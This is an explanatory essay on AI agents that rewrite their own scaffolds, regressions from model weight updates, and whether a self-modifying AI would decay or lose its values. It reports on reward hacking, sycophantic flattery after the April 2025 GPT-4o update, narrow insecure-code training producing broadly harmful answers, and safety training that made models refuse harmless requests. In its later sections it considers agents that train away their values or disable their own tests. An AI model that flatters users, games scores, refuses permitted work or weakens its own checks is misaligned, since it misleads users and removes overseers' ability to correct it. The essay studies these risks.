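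Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, compared several ways of choosing changes, with two models and two benchmarks. In all four combinations, choosing parents by the Huxley-Gödel method produced a better final agent than choosing them by their own scores. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Huxley-Gödel method tested at least 144 new agents per run, while the other method spent most of its tests on calibration and tested only 24. Darzi and colleagues also tried to predict how well a changed agent would do by looking at the text of the change before running it. The rank correlation between prediction and result was only 0.18 to 0.34, so an agent would struggle to apply the rule for a single change.

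Technical debt could explain why good agents sometimes have poor descendants. A change can raise an agent's score today but leave code that makes the next change harder, as the water company's copied price calculations did. Researchers can detect this debt by looking at how the agent's descendants perform, but not by testing the current program.

Other explanations are possible. Scores from a few dozen tasks are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. An agent with more descendants also has more chances of producing a very good one. To show that debt was responsible, researchers would have to make the same change to both agents and compare how often it failed. Some evidence of this kind exists for agents that maintain other people's software. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) attributes most of the later difficulty to inherited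 test failures that agents almost never repair.

### Later systems

In September 2026 the company Weco AI published a longer experiment on its own research agent, AIDE (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*). One agent spent eight days rewriting another that does machine learning and optimization work, and proposed 99 rewrites. The system accepted the seven that beat the best version so far on data hidden from the agent under test.

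The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while a version that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. One further run accepted only two rewrites and another only four, so the longest list of improvements came from the most successful of three attempts. The same agent proposed the rewrites throughout the main run. Srikanth and colleagues also tried one of the improved agents in that role. The system accepted some of its rewrites, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at proposing them.

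The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on four other benchmarks, but an earlier version, from step 47, had higher average scores than the final agent on two of them, machine learning competitions and weather forecasting. A rewrite that raises an agent's average score can still make it worse at particular jobs, and people who use it for those jobs may see that as a regression.

*Reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without doing the job the score is supposed to measure, also declined without anyone selecting against it. On a separate set of programming tasks, its rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the human-designed agent. Srikanth and colleagues had kept the score that an agent could see separate from the one that determined whether it survived, which may have made reward hacking less effective. The finding comes from one run and from the company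 that makes the agent.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve the diagnosis that comes before each change. Earlier systems typically looked at one failed task at a time. If an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of the scaffold, any of the five could be at fault. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those parts, and one defect caused both failures, the defect must be in one of those two. The system can also compare a failed attempt with a successful attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

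With these comparisons, an agent using a fairly small Qwen model improved from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, without any change to the model. The improved scaffold scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some of the gain may be specific to Polyglot, but the result suggests that scaffold changes could achieve more than the low scores of 2025, and that better diagnosis can make up for some of an agent's ignorance about its own code.

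*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces its changes. Live-SWE-agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), edits its tools while working on a task.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that edits a coding agent without using task scores. The system tries several changes in parallel, discards any that fail a basic check and combines what it learns from the rest into a single edit. If the edited agent fails a further check, the system keeps the old one. This takes less compute than running a benchmark, but it is more likely to let through useless changes that do no obvious harm.

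### How close this is to legacy code

These experiments show that agents can improve their own scaffolds and that many attempts fail. They provide less evidence about what an agent would do with a large old program, because the researchers mostly avoided that problem. Zhang and colleagues chose a lightweight starting agent, and Srikanth and colleagues started from a pared-down version of AIDE. The scaffold in Darzi and colleagues' study was only a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, tests it and tries once more. These programs are all far smaller than the telephone switch software that Eick and colleagues studied.

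The programs are also young, so they have no retired authors or forgotten special cases such as the meters with five dials. When the Darwin Gödel Machine looks for an improvement, it gives the diagnosing model the agent's code along with the record of a failure. Nobody could do that with the tax authority's master file and everything that depends on it. Ignorance of the code was therefore a much smaller obstacle than it is in legacy systems.

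Failed agents also cost little. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the first ten tasks cost roughly $58. If 49% of new agents are broken and each wastes that amount, the expected loss is about $28 per attempt. That is easily tolerable in a search, but an agent running a bank's payments could not accept a 49% chance of breaking itself unless it made the change on a copy and could tell that the copy worked before switching over.

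It would be harder to tell whether a change had broken something if other people and programs relied on the agent. The experimental agents had no customers, so Hyrum's law hardly applied to them. A child agent that wrote its reports in a new format was not penalized if it solved the same tasks. Somebody may depend on a deployed agent's old format, and the benchmark would not test for it.

Agents in everyday use may already be collecting some legacy material. *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026) studies changes that coding agents such as Claude Code propose after a session and a person then approves. An agent might leave a note for later sessions about how to run a project's tests, or which tests already fail. The note may apply to only one task, or the agent may never read it again, or may read it and act no differently. It may also go out of date, for example when someone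 repairs the failing test. A few such notes are harmless, but after some years an agent could have thousands, with nobody sure which still matter.

The experiments offer limited evidence about whether an agent would keep its values as it edits its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine required each new agent to run and to be able to edit code. A scaffold instruction not to cheat customers could disappear without affecting either test, or remain for 80 rounds because no proposed edit changed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. This resembles Hanson's protected values, and it would work only if that part could detect when a change had altered the agent's behavior.

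Much of what would count as such an agent's values is probably in the language model, which learned during training how to treat people and which requests to refuse. The weights stayed fixed in all these experiments, so a bad edit could not damage the values stored there, although a new scaffold could still change how the model applied them.

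## Regressions when a model's weights are changed

The self-editing agents changed their prompts and tools but not the underlying language model. AI companies do change their models' weights, usually by training them further, and release the results as updates. Weights lack much of what helps programmers manage old code, such as named parts and the comments a careful programmer leaves to explain the odd ones. A language model has billions of weights that training adjusted together, and nobody decided what any one of them is for.

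### One number, many jobs

Even a model with two weights can be awkward to correct. Suppose the water company predicts each household's monthly use by allowing 10 units per person and 5 units per 100 square metres of garden. It predicts 20 units for a couple with no garden, but such couples use 24. A programmer could fix this in ordinary code by adding a line for couples without gardens, but in the model she can only change the weights.

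| Household | Original prediction | After raising the person weight to 12 | After also cutting the garden weight to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, no garden | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Five people, 400 m² of garden | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| One person, 400 m² of garden | 30 | 32 | 22 |

The first change corrects the prediction for the couple but spoils the one for the family of five. The second restores the family's prediction but spoils the one for the person living alone.

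It can be just as hard to tell whether a weight is safe to delete. If the programmer set the garden weight to zero and tested only a district of flats, the predictions would stay the same and the weight would look useless, but predictions for the suburbs would be badly wrong.

A larger model gives training more weights to adjust. With billions of them, training can often correct one answer while barely changing most others. But nobody can tell by reading the weights which other answers will change, so developers have to run the new model to find out.

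Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, sum up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The Google engineers were writing about machine learning in general, some years before today's chatbots. If a team adds, removes or alters one input, retraining may change the weight on every other input. The principle also applies to the choice of training data and the training settings. Taken literally, it overstates the problem, since an update usually leaves most answers intact, but it is a fair warning to check everywhere for damage.

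### Technical debt around a model

Machine-learning systems also have their own kinds of legacy material. Sculley and colleagues describe inputs that became redundant when engineers added better ones. Nobody notices, because the model still works. In their example, a company changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and new ones in the model. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails on products for which it still relied on them.

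They recommend finding such inputs by removing each one in turn and measuring how much worse the model gets. This works less well when two inputs carry the same information. Each looks useless while the other is present, so a team that tested them separately and then removed both would lose information the model needed.

Improving one part can also make the whole system worse. Suppose three models vote on whether each of ten meters is faulty.

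| | Meters model A gets wrong | Meters model B gets wrong | Meters model C gets wrong | Meters the vote gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | None |
| After improving A | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |

Model A now makes two mistakes instead of three, but B makes the same two, so together they outvote C. A similar problem arises when engineers train a second model to correct the first one's errors. If someone later fixes those errors, the second model's corrections become mistakes. Sculley and colleagues warn that a chain of such corrections can reach a deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

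They also describe other teams using a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. This is another example of Hyrum's law, and it can make even improving the model difficult.

### Counting what an update breaks

A *negative flip* is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose a model goes from 90 correct answers in 100 to 92 by gaining five and losing three. Its accuracy has risen by two points, but 3 of the 90 cases that used to work, or 3.3%, now fail. The model could also have reached 92 by gaining two and losing none, or by gaining ten and losing eight, so the same rise in accuracy can come with the loss of anywhere from zero to 8.9% of the working cases.

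Published regression rates can't always be compared directly, because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all cases, which gives 3% in the example. Other papers divide only by the cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. The gap grows as the old model's accuracy falls.

Ordinary training does not specifically prevent negative flips. It reduces the overall chance of error across all examples without limiting what happens to any one of them, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains. An update can also make a model easier to fool with deliberately altered inputs.

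In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in five updates to fairly small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. They ran six benchmarks on each update and calculated the flips as a share of the answers the old model had got right.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Share of correct answers lost |
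|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 25% to 29% |
| GPQA (multiple choice, hard science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29% to 47% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 3% to 24% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5% to 55% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10% to 25% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10% to 14% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but every update introduced new failures on every benchmark. The most extreme case was Mistral on MATH, where the new version failed 248 of the 449 problems that the old one had solved, yet still scored 1.8 points higher overall.

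Some failures were elementary. One problem asked for the weekly income of a woman who teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 apiece. Qwen2.5 correctly answered $7,425, the income from 33 classes. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the income from 13, as though it had counted only one weekday.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and the old models scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose a model can reliably answer 10 questions in 100 and guesses on the other 90, getting about 22 of them right. A new model that can reliably answer the same 10 and makes fresh guesses on the rest would lose about three-quarters of those 22, for a flip rate of roughly 50% with no loss of ability. On MMLU-Pro, if one lost answer and one kept answer were picked at random, the old model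 would have been less confident in the lost one 74% to 84% of the time.

On HumanEval that figure was only 44% to 64%. A model is unlikely to write a working program by luck, so the programming losses are better evidence that updates break real abilities. The numbers are small, though, with 10 to 17 HumanEval problems lost per update.

### The same update under two prompts

Newer models have the problem too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of several models to grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the results with human grades. They kept the prompts the same and changed only the model.

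With a simple prompt that asks for a grade directly, moving from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of judgements from right to wrong, and moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini did the same to 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe these figures as shares of what the older model got right, but they fit the accuracy figures only as shares of all judgements. Accuracy fell by 21 points between the two GPT models, from about 58% to about 37%. Losing 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements would have lowered it by at most 16 points. As shares of the older models' correct judgements, the losses are about 5% for Gemini and almost half for GPT.

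With a second prompt, which breaks each grade down into a list of questions about the passage, GPT-5 Mini agreed with people more often than GPT-4o Mini did, so it was not simply a worse judge. A prompt that works well with one model may work poorly with the next, which gives a company that has spent months perfecting its prompts a reason to stay with the old model.

Rolling back to an older version also causes regressions once people have come to rely on what the new version does well. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of all judgements under the simple prompt, while downgrading from 3.1 to 3 would lose 21.8%.

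### Keeping what already works

Researchers have tried to reduce negative flips by limiting the flip rate, possibly to zero, and looking for the best model within that limit, according to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026). In practice this means ordinary training plus *distillation*, which rewards the new model for giving the same outputs as the old one. Researchers have also combined the answers of several models, which should reduce the effect of any one model's quirks.

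A new model distilled to copy the old one closely will also copy its mistakes, unless the developers know which answers were right. Stronger distillation therefore limits how much an update can improve the model.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* describes a more cautious way to teach a model when not to answer. The method leaves the model's answers unchanged and adds only the option of withholding one. The developers then set the threshold for withholding by checking how many correct answers it would suppress.

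A company can also keep the old model running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested this in three cases, sending a tenth of requests to the old model. In the best case, an update of Gemma tested on HumanEval, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two cases showed no clear gain, because the old model also got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose which warning signs to use for picking requests after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance might do worse.

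Some of those signs come from comparing the two models' probabilities, which requires running both models on every request. The old model would then be legacy software, kept for a few cases that nobody can list in advance.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known model regression came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

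The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward during training for the kinds of answer that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

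Changes that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, and each of two new signals gives the flattering answer 2 more. If only one new signal is added, the honest answer still scores higher, 8 to 7, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead, 9 to 8.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its automatic tests generally gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release checks tested for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

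The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked technically. OpenAI still had the old weights, and restoring them brought back the old behaviour without anyone having to find out which weights had changed. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the rollback could not undo the advice some of them had already received. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behavioural problems to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

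The small user trial is the most worrying part of the story for the argument about values. It measured roughly what a company competing for users would want to increase, and the version that was less honest with them scored better. A system that selected its own updates by such a measure would have kept this one. OpenAI reversed the update because people judged the model's behaviour by a standard that the trial did not measure.

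### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI was trying to change ChatGPT's general manner, so a broad effect is perhaps unsurprising. But training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

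Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second comparison is more informative because if bad code alone had caused the change, presenting it as a lesson should have made little difference. A plausible explanation is that the models learned something about the sort of assistant that slips security holes into a user's program unasked, and applied it elsewhere.

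An agent that trained itself to be more competitive might run the same risk. If the water company's agent learned from examples of hiding a charge in the small print, it might become slightly better at raising revenue but much less trustworthy about everything else, even if no one intended to change its values.

Good behaviour does not necessarily spread in the same way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train a small model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it was reading. When the agents worked to improve the score on a single benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark for the same weakness and lowered the model's score on a third.

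The two experiments show how hard it is to predict from the training examples alone how much of a model's behaviour a change will affect. Because they used different models and methods, they aren't evidence that bad behaviour spreads more easily than good.

### Ten failures reduced, and what it cost

The main experiment by Chen and colleagues is the best evidence that people, or agents, can deliberately change a model's behaviour without damaging the rest of it. It covered ten known failings, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a model of 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, which made it harder to succeed by learning the quirks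 of one.

For all ten failings, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also reduced almost every failing in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are strong evidence against the idea that any change to the weights is likely to ruin a model, although almost none of the ten failings disappeared.

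To check for harm elsewhere, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows exact instructions. They rejected a method only if its score's margin of error lay entirely below the original model's.

That test is lenient. A score of 70% on 200 prompts has a margin of about six points either way, so a new model could score more than ten points lower and still pass, as at least one did. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven, though in one case the mathematics score fell by ten points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

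Any one of those falls could be chance, but if the true effect were zero and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about 1 time in 1,000. The results were not fully independent, because the ten cases shared the same prompts and only five original models. Even so, some loss of instruction-following looks likely. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but not a smaller decline. The check also compares averages, so it would miss a model that lost ten correct answers and gained ten others.

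To limit such damage, about 63% of the agents' methods either penalized outputs that differed from the original model's, much like distillation, or mixed some ordinary training examples in with the new ones.

### Safer models that refuse too much

A method that fixes one safety problem could make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also had agents work on ten at once in two larger models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. They added checks for several ways a model can seem safer without being safer, such as talking nonsense, recognizing that it is being tested, or refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones.

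Excessive refusal was the main problem. In the 32-billion-weight model, the checks rejected 73 of 340 attempts, and in 69 of those the model had become too quick to refuse. The highest-scoring attempt was among them. It scored 48 overall, against 22 for the best attempt that passed, and did better on nine of the ten safety measures. In a separate experiment with a single benchmark, one rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

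The ten safety problems conflicted with one another much less. About a third of the attempts on the 32-billion-weight model improved all ten. The measure of help with harmful tasks got worse most often, in 135 attempts, though rarely by enough to fail the check.

Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve the safety of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 raised the model's safety score to 65% in about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. Chen and colleagues have not tested whether such improvements survive further training on other tasks, which any model in commercial use is likely to get.

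Training can change an agent's values even if they are spread through billions of weights and hard to locate, because it adjusts all the weights it is allowed to in whatever direction raises the score. Chen and colleagues needed only half an hour of training to improve how small models dealt with deception and power seeking. An agent with a competitive reason to drop a rule could presumably train in the opposite direction, and might lose only a little general ability.

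The agent could use the same methods to protect a value it wanted to keep, such as honesty. It could include examples of honest dealing in every round of training, penalize drift from its old answers to them, and reject updates that failed an honesty test. These methods depend on good examples and good tests, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose failings that already had public benchmarks.

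*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many of the tasks involved in making AI systems safe have no clear measure of success, and that research done by agents could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Everyone involved would then be confident in an unsafe system. An agent could measure fairly well whether an update had made a model worse at mathematics or more willing to help with an obvious crime, but it would be much harder to tell whether the model would still treat a customer fairly in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

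## Whether a self-modifying AI would grow old

Developers test model updates one at a time, but an agent that kept rewriting itself would go through a long series of changes. It might become harder and harder to change, as Robin Hanson expects of large adaptive systems. Small errors that its tests missed might also accumulate until it no longer had the values it started with.

### Architecture and content

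In *Why Does Software Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson hypothesizes that systems that adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He distinguishes a system's *content*, which people can easily add or change without changing the rest of the system, from its *architecture*, which is everything else, though he allows that there are degrees. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change.

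In the water company's program, the price of a unit is content, while the assumption that each customer has one meter reading a month is architecture. Suppose the company installs meters that report every hour and wants to charge more for water used on summer afternoons. The price calculations, the customer file and the layout of the bill are all built around one monthly reading, so all must change. The program may have had five such parts in its first year and could have fifty after thirty years of additions, even if programmers wrote every addition carefully. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock* (2025), a write-up of an interview with Hanson, distinguishes this rot, which builds up even in clean code, from technical debt, which comes from cutting corners.

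In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson applied the idea to ems, which are software copies of scanned human brains. He guessed that an em would become fragile with experience, and that after a few subjective centuries a copy of a freshly scanned young human would have to replace it. His doubts about an endlessly improving superintelligence rest on the same idea.

### Lemire's reply

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, his 2015 reply to Hanson, Lemire points to old programs that became more flexible through heavy change. Linux began as a way to run Unix on PCs with Intel's 386 processor, and now runs much of the internet and underlies Android phones. When Lemire wrote, it had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers. The name of the web server Apache is a pun on how often programmers had patched it. Start-ups can build on these programs cheaply. If old software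 grew inflexible, start-ups would have to rewrite it before building on it.

Lemire gives much of the credit to modularity. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in the sound driver, which may have a few thousand lines, so nobody has to search the millions of others. Tests and version control help too. He thinks old programs usually fail because people stop maintaining them while everything around them changes. He admits that a mistake in a low-level part can cause strange results in the parts built on it, and that this may limit how many layers a system can have.

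Lemire argues that if Hanson were right, researchers should be able to measure a program's age by the damage its programmers had done, and a heavily developed program such as Linux should age faster than one that programmers rarely touch. He believes the opposite is true. He sees no reason why an AI could not keep learning almost forever, and he expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

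### Hanson's answer and his exception

About a year later, Hanson answered that programs like Linux and Apache grow old and large because their core architecture suits a stable problem, and that people mostly have to start again when a new problem needs a different architecture. Lemire had also attributed starting again to young programmers' taste for fresh code, but Hanson thinks it happens far too often for that to explain it.

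The answer is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If an old program remains flexible, anyone can say that its architecture never had to change. Linux, for example, moved from desktop computers to phones, which looks like a new context. To avoid circular reasoning, Hanson would have to say in advance which parts of a program are architecture.

A commenter on Overcoming Bias distinguishes architectures that lose flexibility as people bend them to support particular content from those that were never flexible enough for the new job. Only the loss of flexibility is ageing. The C language is awkward for writing code that handles any type of data because its designers did not plan for that, not because later changes spoiled it. The telephone switch designed on the assumption that telephones stay in one place is a mixed case. The assumption was there from the start, but removing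 it probably became harder as programmers built more code on it.

On Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows an exception for generalist species. If every species became less adaptable as it adapted, life would eventually have lost the ability to cope with change. Specialized species do seem to die out more easily, but generalists seem to stay adaptable over very long periods. He suspects that preventing decay always takes a lot of resources, and that evolution has kept preventing it in generalist species while letting individual animals age. An AI might therefore be able to avoid ageing by devoting a lot of resources to it, or it might age like an animal while its line of successors stayed adaptable.

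He put it more simply in 2025, telling Scalable Path that "large systems that have been modified end up harder to modify." He accepted that replacing a program piece by piece works, but thought it only delayed the end, and said that very few systems last 40 to 50 years without a complete restart. The US tax authority's master file has lasted longer, but the agency has no competitors and has spent years trying to replace it.

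Neither man's examples settle what would happen to a neural network. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argues that ordinary programs rot partly because most versions between one working program and another are broken. Training changes a network's weights gradually, and the intermediate versions still work, so the network can use what it already knows to learn a new task. A reply objects that networks have some architecture too, and that any complex systems they design should run into the same trouble. An agent's scaffold could then age even if its weights did not. A network can also start to get many questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, even while its average performance holds up, as the measurements of negative flips showed.

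Coding agents make a fairer test possible. Researchers could take versions of one program from its second, tenth and twentieth years and give each version to fresh copies of the same agent. Each copy would make a small addition and change an assumption that the researchers had listed beforehand as architecture. Because older versions are usually larger, the researchers would also need a newly designed program with the same functions for comparison. Hanson should expect the old program to be much harder to work on than the new one when the architecture has to change. Lemire should expect it to be no harder, and perhaps easier. For now, the studies of the telephone switch give Hanson some support and the open-source studies give Lemire some, but neither set shows that decay is inevitable.

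### A small risk taken many times

An agent that became hard to change might at least keep its values, whereas accumulated errors could destroy them. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that an AI that does not prove its changes correct will certainly go wrong over a billion self-modifications. His reason is that each change brings a separate chance of failure.

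If each of n changes has a probability p of doing lasting harm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such harm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each change an agent makes to itself has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If its tests catch and reverse 99% of the harmful changes, the risk of lasting harm falls to 0.001% per change.

| Number of changes | Risk with no tests | Risk if tests catch 99% of harms |
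|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 100,000 | Almost certain | 63% |
| 1 billion | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The tests make 1,000 changes fairly safe, but they are not enough for an agent that makes a billion. To keep the total risk over a billion changes below 1%, the risk per change would have to be about 1 in 100 billion. Confirming such a low rate by ordinary testing would take roughly 300 billion trials without a failure. Yudkowsky therefore considers statistical tests unsuitable for changes that could affect an AI's goals (*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, 2013).

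A mathematical proof is as reliable as its axioms, so if the axioms are true, the billionth proof is as reliable as the first. The agent therefore takes the risk of a false axiom once, however many changes it makes.

Proof has its own difficulty, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and wants to build a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It would try to show that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove this about itself. The agent could approve a successor with weaker rules, but the rules would then weaken with each generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways around the obstacle in simple settings. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide, and Yudkowsky describes the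 work as very far from how a realistic AI would operate.

### Whether the failures are independent

The figures in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the risks of different changes are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent's way of checking its changes has a serious flaw, in which case 1% of its changes do lasting harm. Otherwise, no change does harm. The average risk per change is still 0.1%, but the risk over 1,000 changes is about 10% instead of 63%, and further changes barely raise it.

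Experience would also be informative. If the agent made 500 changes and none did harm, the chance that its method was flawed would fall from 10% to less than 0.1%. But that is true only if somebody would have noticed the harm. If the flaw lets through a subtle change in values that no test detects, 500 apparent successes are no reassurance, because the record would look clean with or without the flaw.

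The risk could also shrink as the agent improves. If it starts at 0.1% and each change makes the next one 1% less risky, the total risk stays below 10% even over an unlimited number of changes. But the agent would have to keep getting better at checking its changes, and they might become harder to check as the agent became more complicated.

Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that an agent would face perhaps tens of important changes, and that talk of billions is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and its earlier designs would by then be obsolete. If thirty changes each carried a 0.1% risk, the total risk would be only about 3%. He adds that related failures tend to occur together, and that an earlier version of a system can monitor its successor.

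A 30% improvement may consist of hundreds of smaller edits, so it could easily be riskier than a single edit. Grouping edits helps mainly because an agent that runs thirty checks instead of a thousand can make each one much more thorough. Christiano estimates that waiting to collect a 30% improvement would slow progress by less than a quarter.

He also thinks programmers rarely make mistakes that leave a program working almost as intended but subtly change its goal. This is more convincing for code than for learned weights, as the experiment with insecure code showed. But the researchers could see that change in the models' answers, and Christiano worries most about errors that hide themselves.

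### When the checks change too

The 1% figure for 1,000 changes also holds only if the tests stay as good as they were. An agent that can rewrite itself may be able to rewrite its tests. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of disabling the tests without anyone noticing, after which they catch nothing. The risk of lasting harm then rises from 1% to about 27%. If the agent instead keeps the tests separate and alters them only ten times, with the same 0.1% chance of disabling them each time, the risk of lasting harm is about 1.3%.

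This is a good reason to change the tests rarely and to check new tests against the old ones. But tests that never change go out of date, because new products bring new ways to cheat customers. If one update weakens the agent's idea of cheating, an update that weakens it further may pass the new tests.

### What proof has cost

The best-known example of proving real software correct is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the code does what a precise specification requires.

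Papers often report that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post, corrects both figures. Much of that time went into libraries that other projects can reuse, leaving 11 person-years for seL4 itself, and people wrote 165,000 of the lines by hand. That is still about 19 lines of proof for every line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed the kernel, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and new research, and thinks it could repeat the work in less than 10.

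Larger systems could take far more work to verify. The same blog post cites a finding that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves, so doubling the length of a specification makes the proof about four times as long. Splitting a system into ten independent modules would, in the simplest case, cut the work to a tenth. According to the post, seL4 could not be split this way because almost everything in it is connected to everything else. An agent whose values affect everything it does could have the same problem.

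Developers also have to repair the proof whenever they change the program. When the seL4 team redesigned how the kernel chooses which task to run next, proving the new version correct took nine person-months. By 2014 the team also had an unproved version of the kernel's main message-passing operation that took 188 processor cycles, compared with 227 for the proved version. The team could have proved the faster version but saw diminishing returns in doing so. Proof makes a change safer, but the work it takes is another reason to leave an inefficient part alone.

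### Whether AI has made proof cheaper

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make this kind of verification a normal part of software engineering, and by 2026 there was some evidence for this. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, including encryption and secure connections. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions, and the work took 20 to 40 times less supervision than comparable verification by hand. For much of the code, though, the proofs showed only that certain runtime errors would not occur, not that the results were correct.

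Other projects report similar savings. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes agents that proved more than 1,200 theorems about three real programs with almost no human labour and found bugs in a drone's autopilot. In *lf-lean*, an account of its own work, the company Theorem Labs reports that AI models translated 97% of 1,276 statements from a textbook into another proof language and proved the translations correct. The company estimates that the proofs would have taken people 2.5 years of labour. However, a textbook is much tidier than a typical old program.

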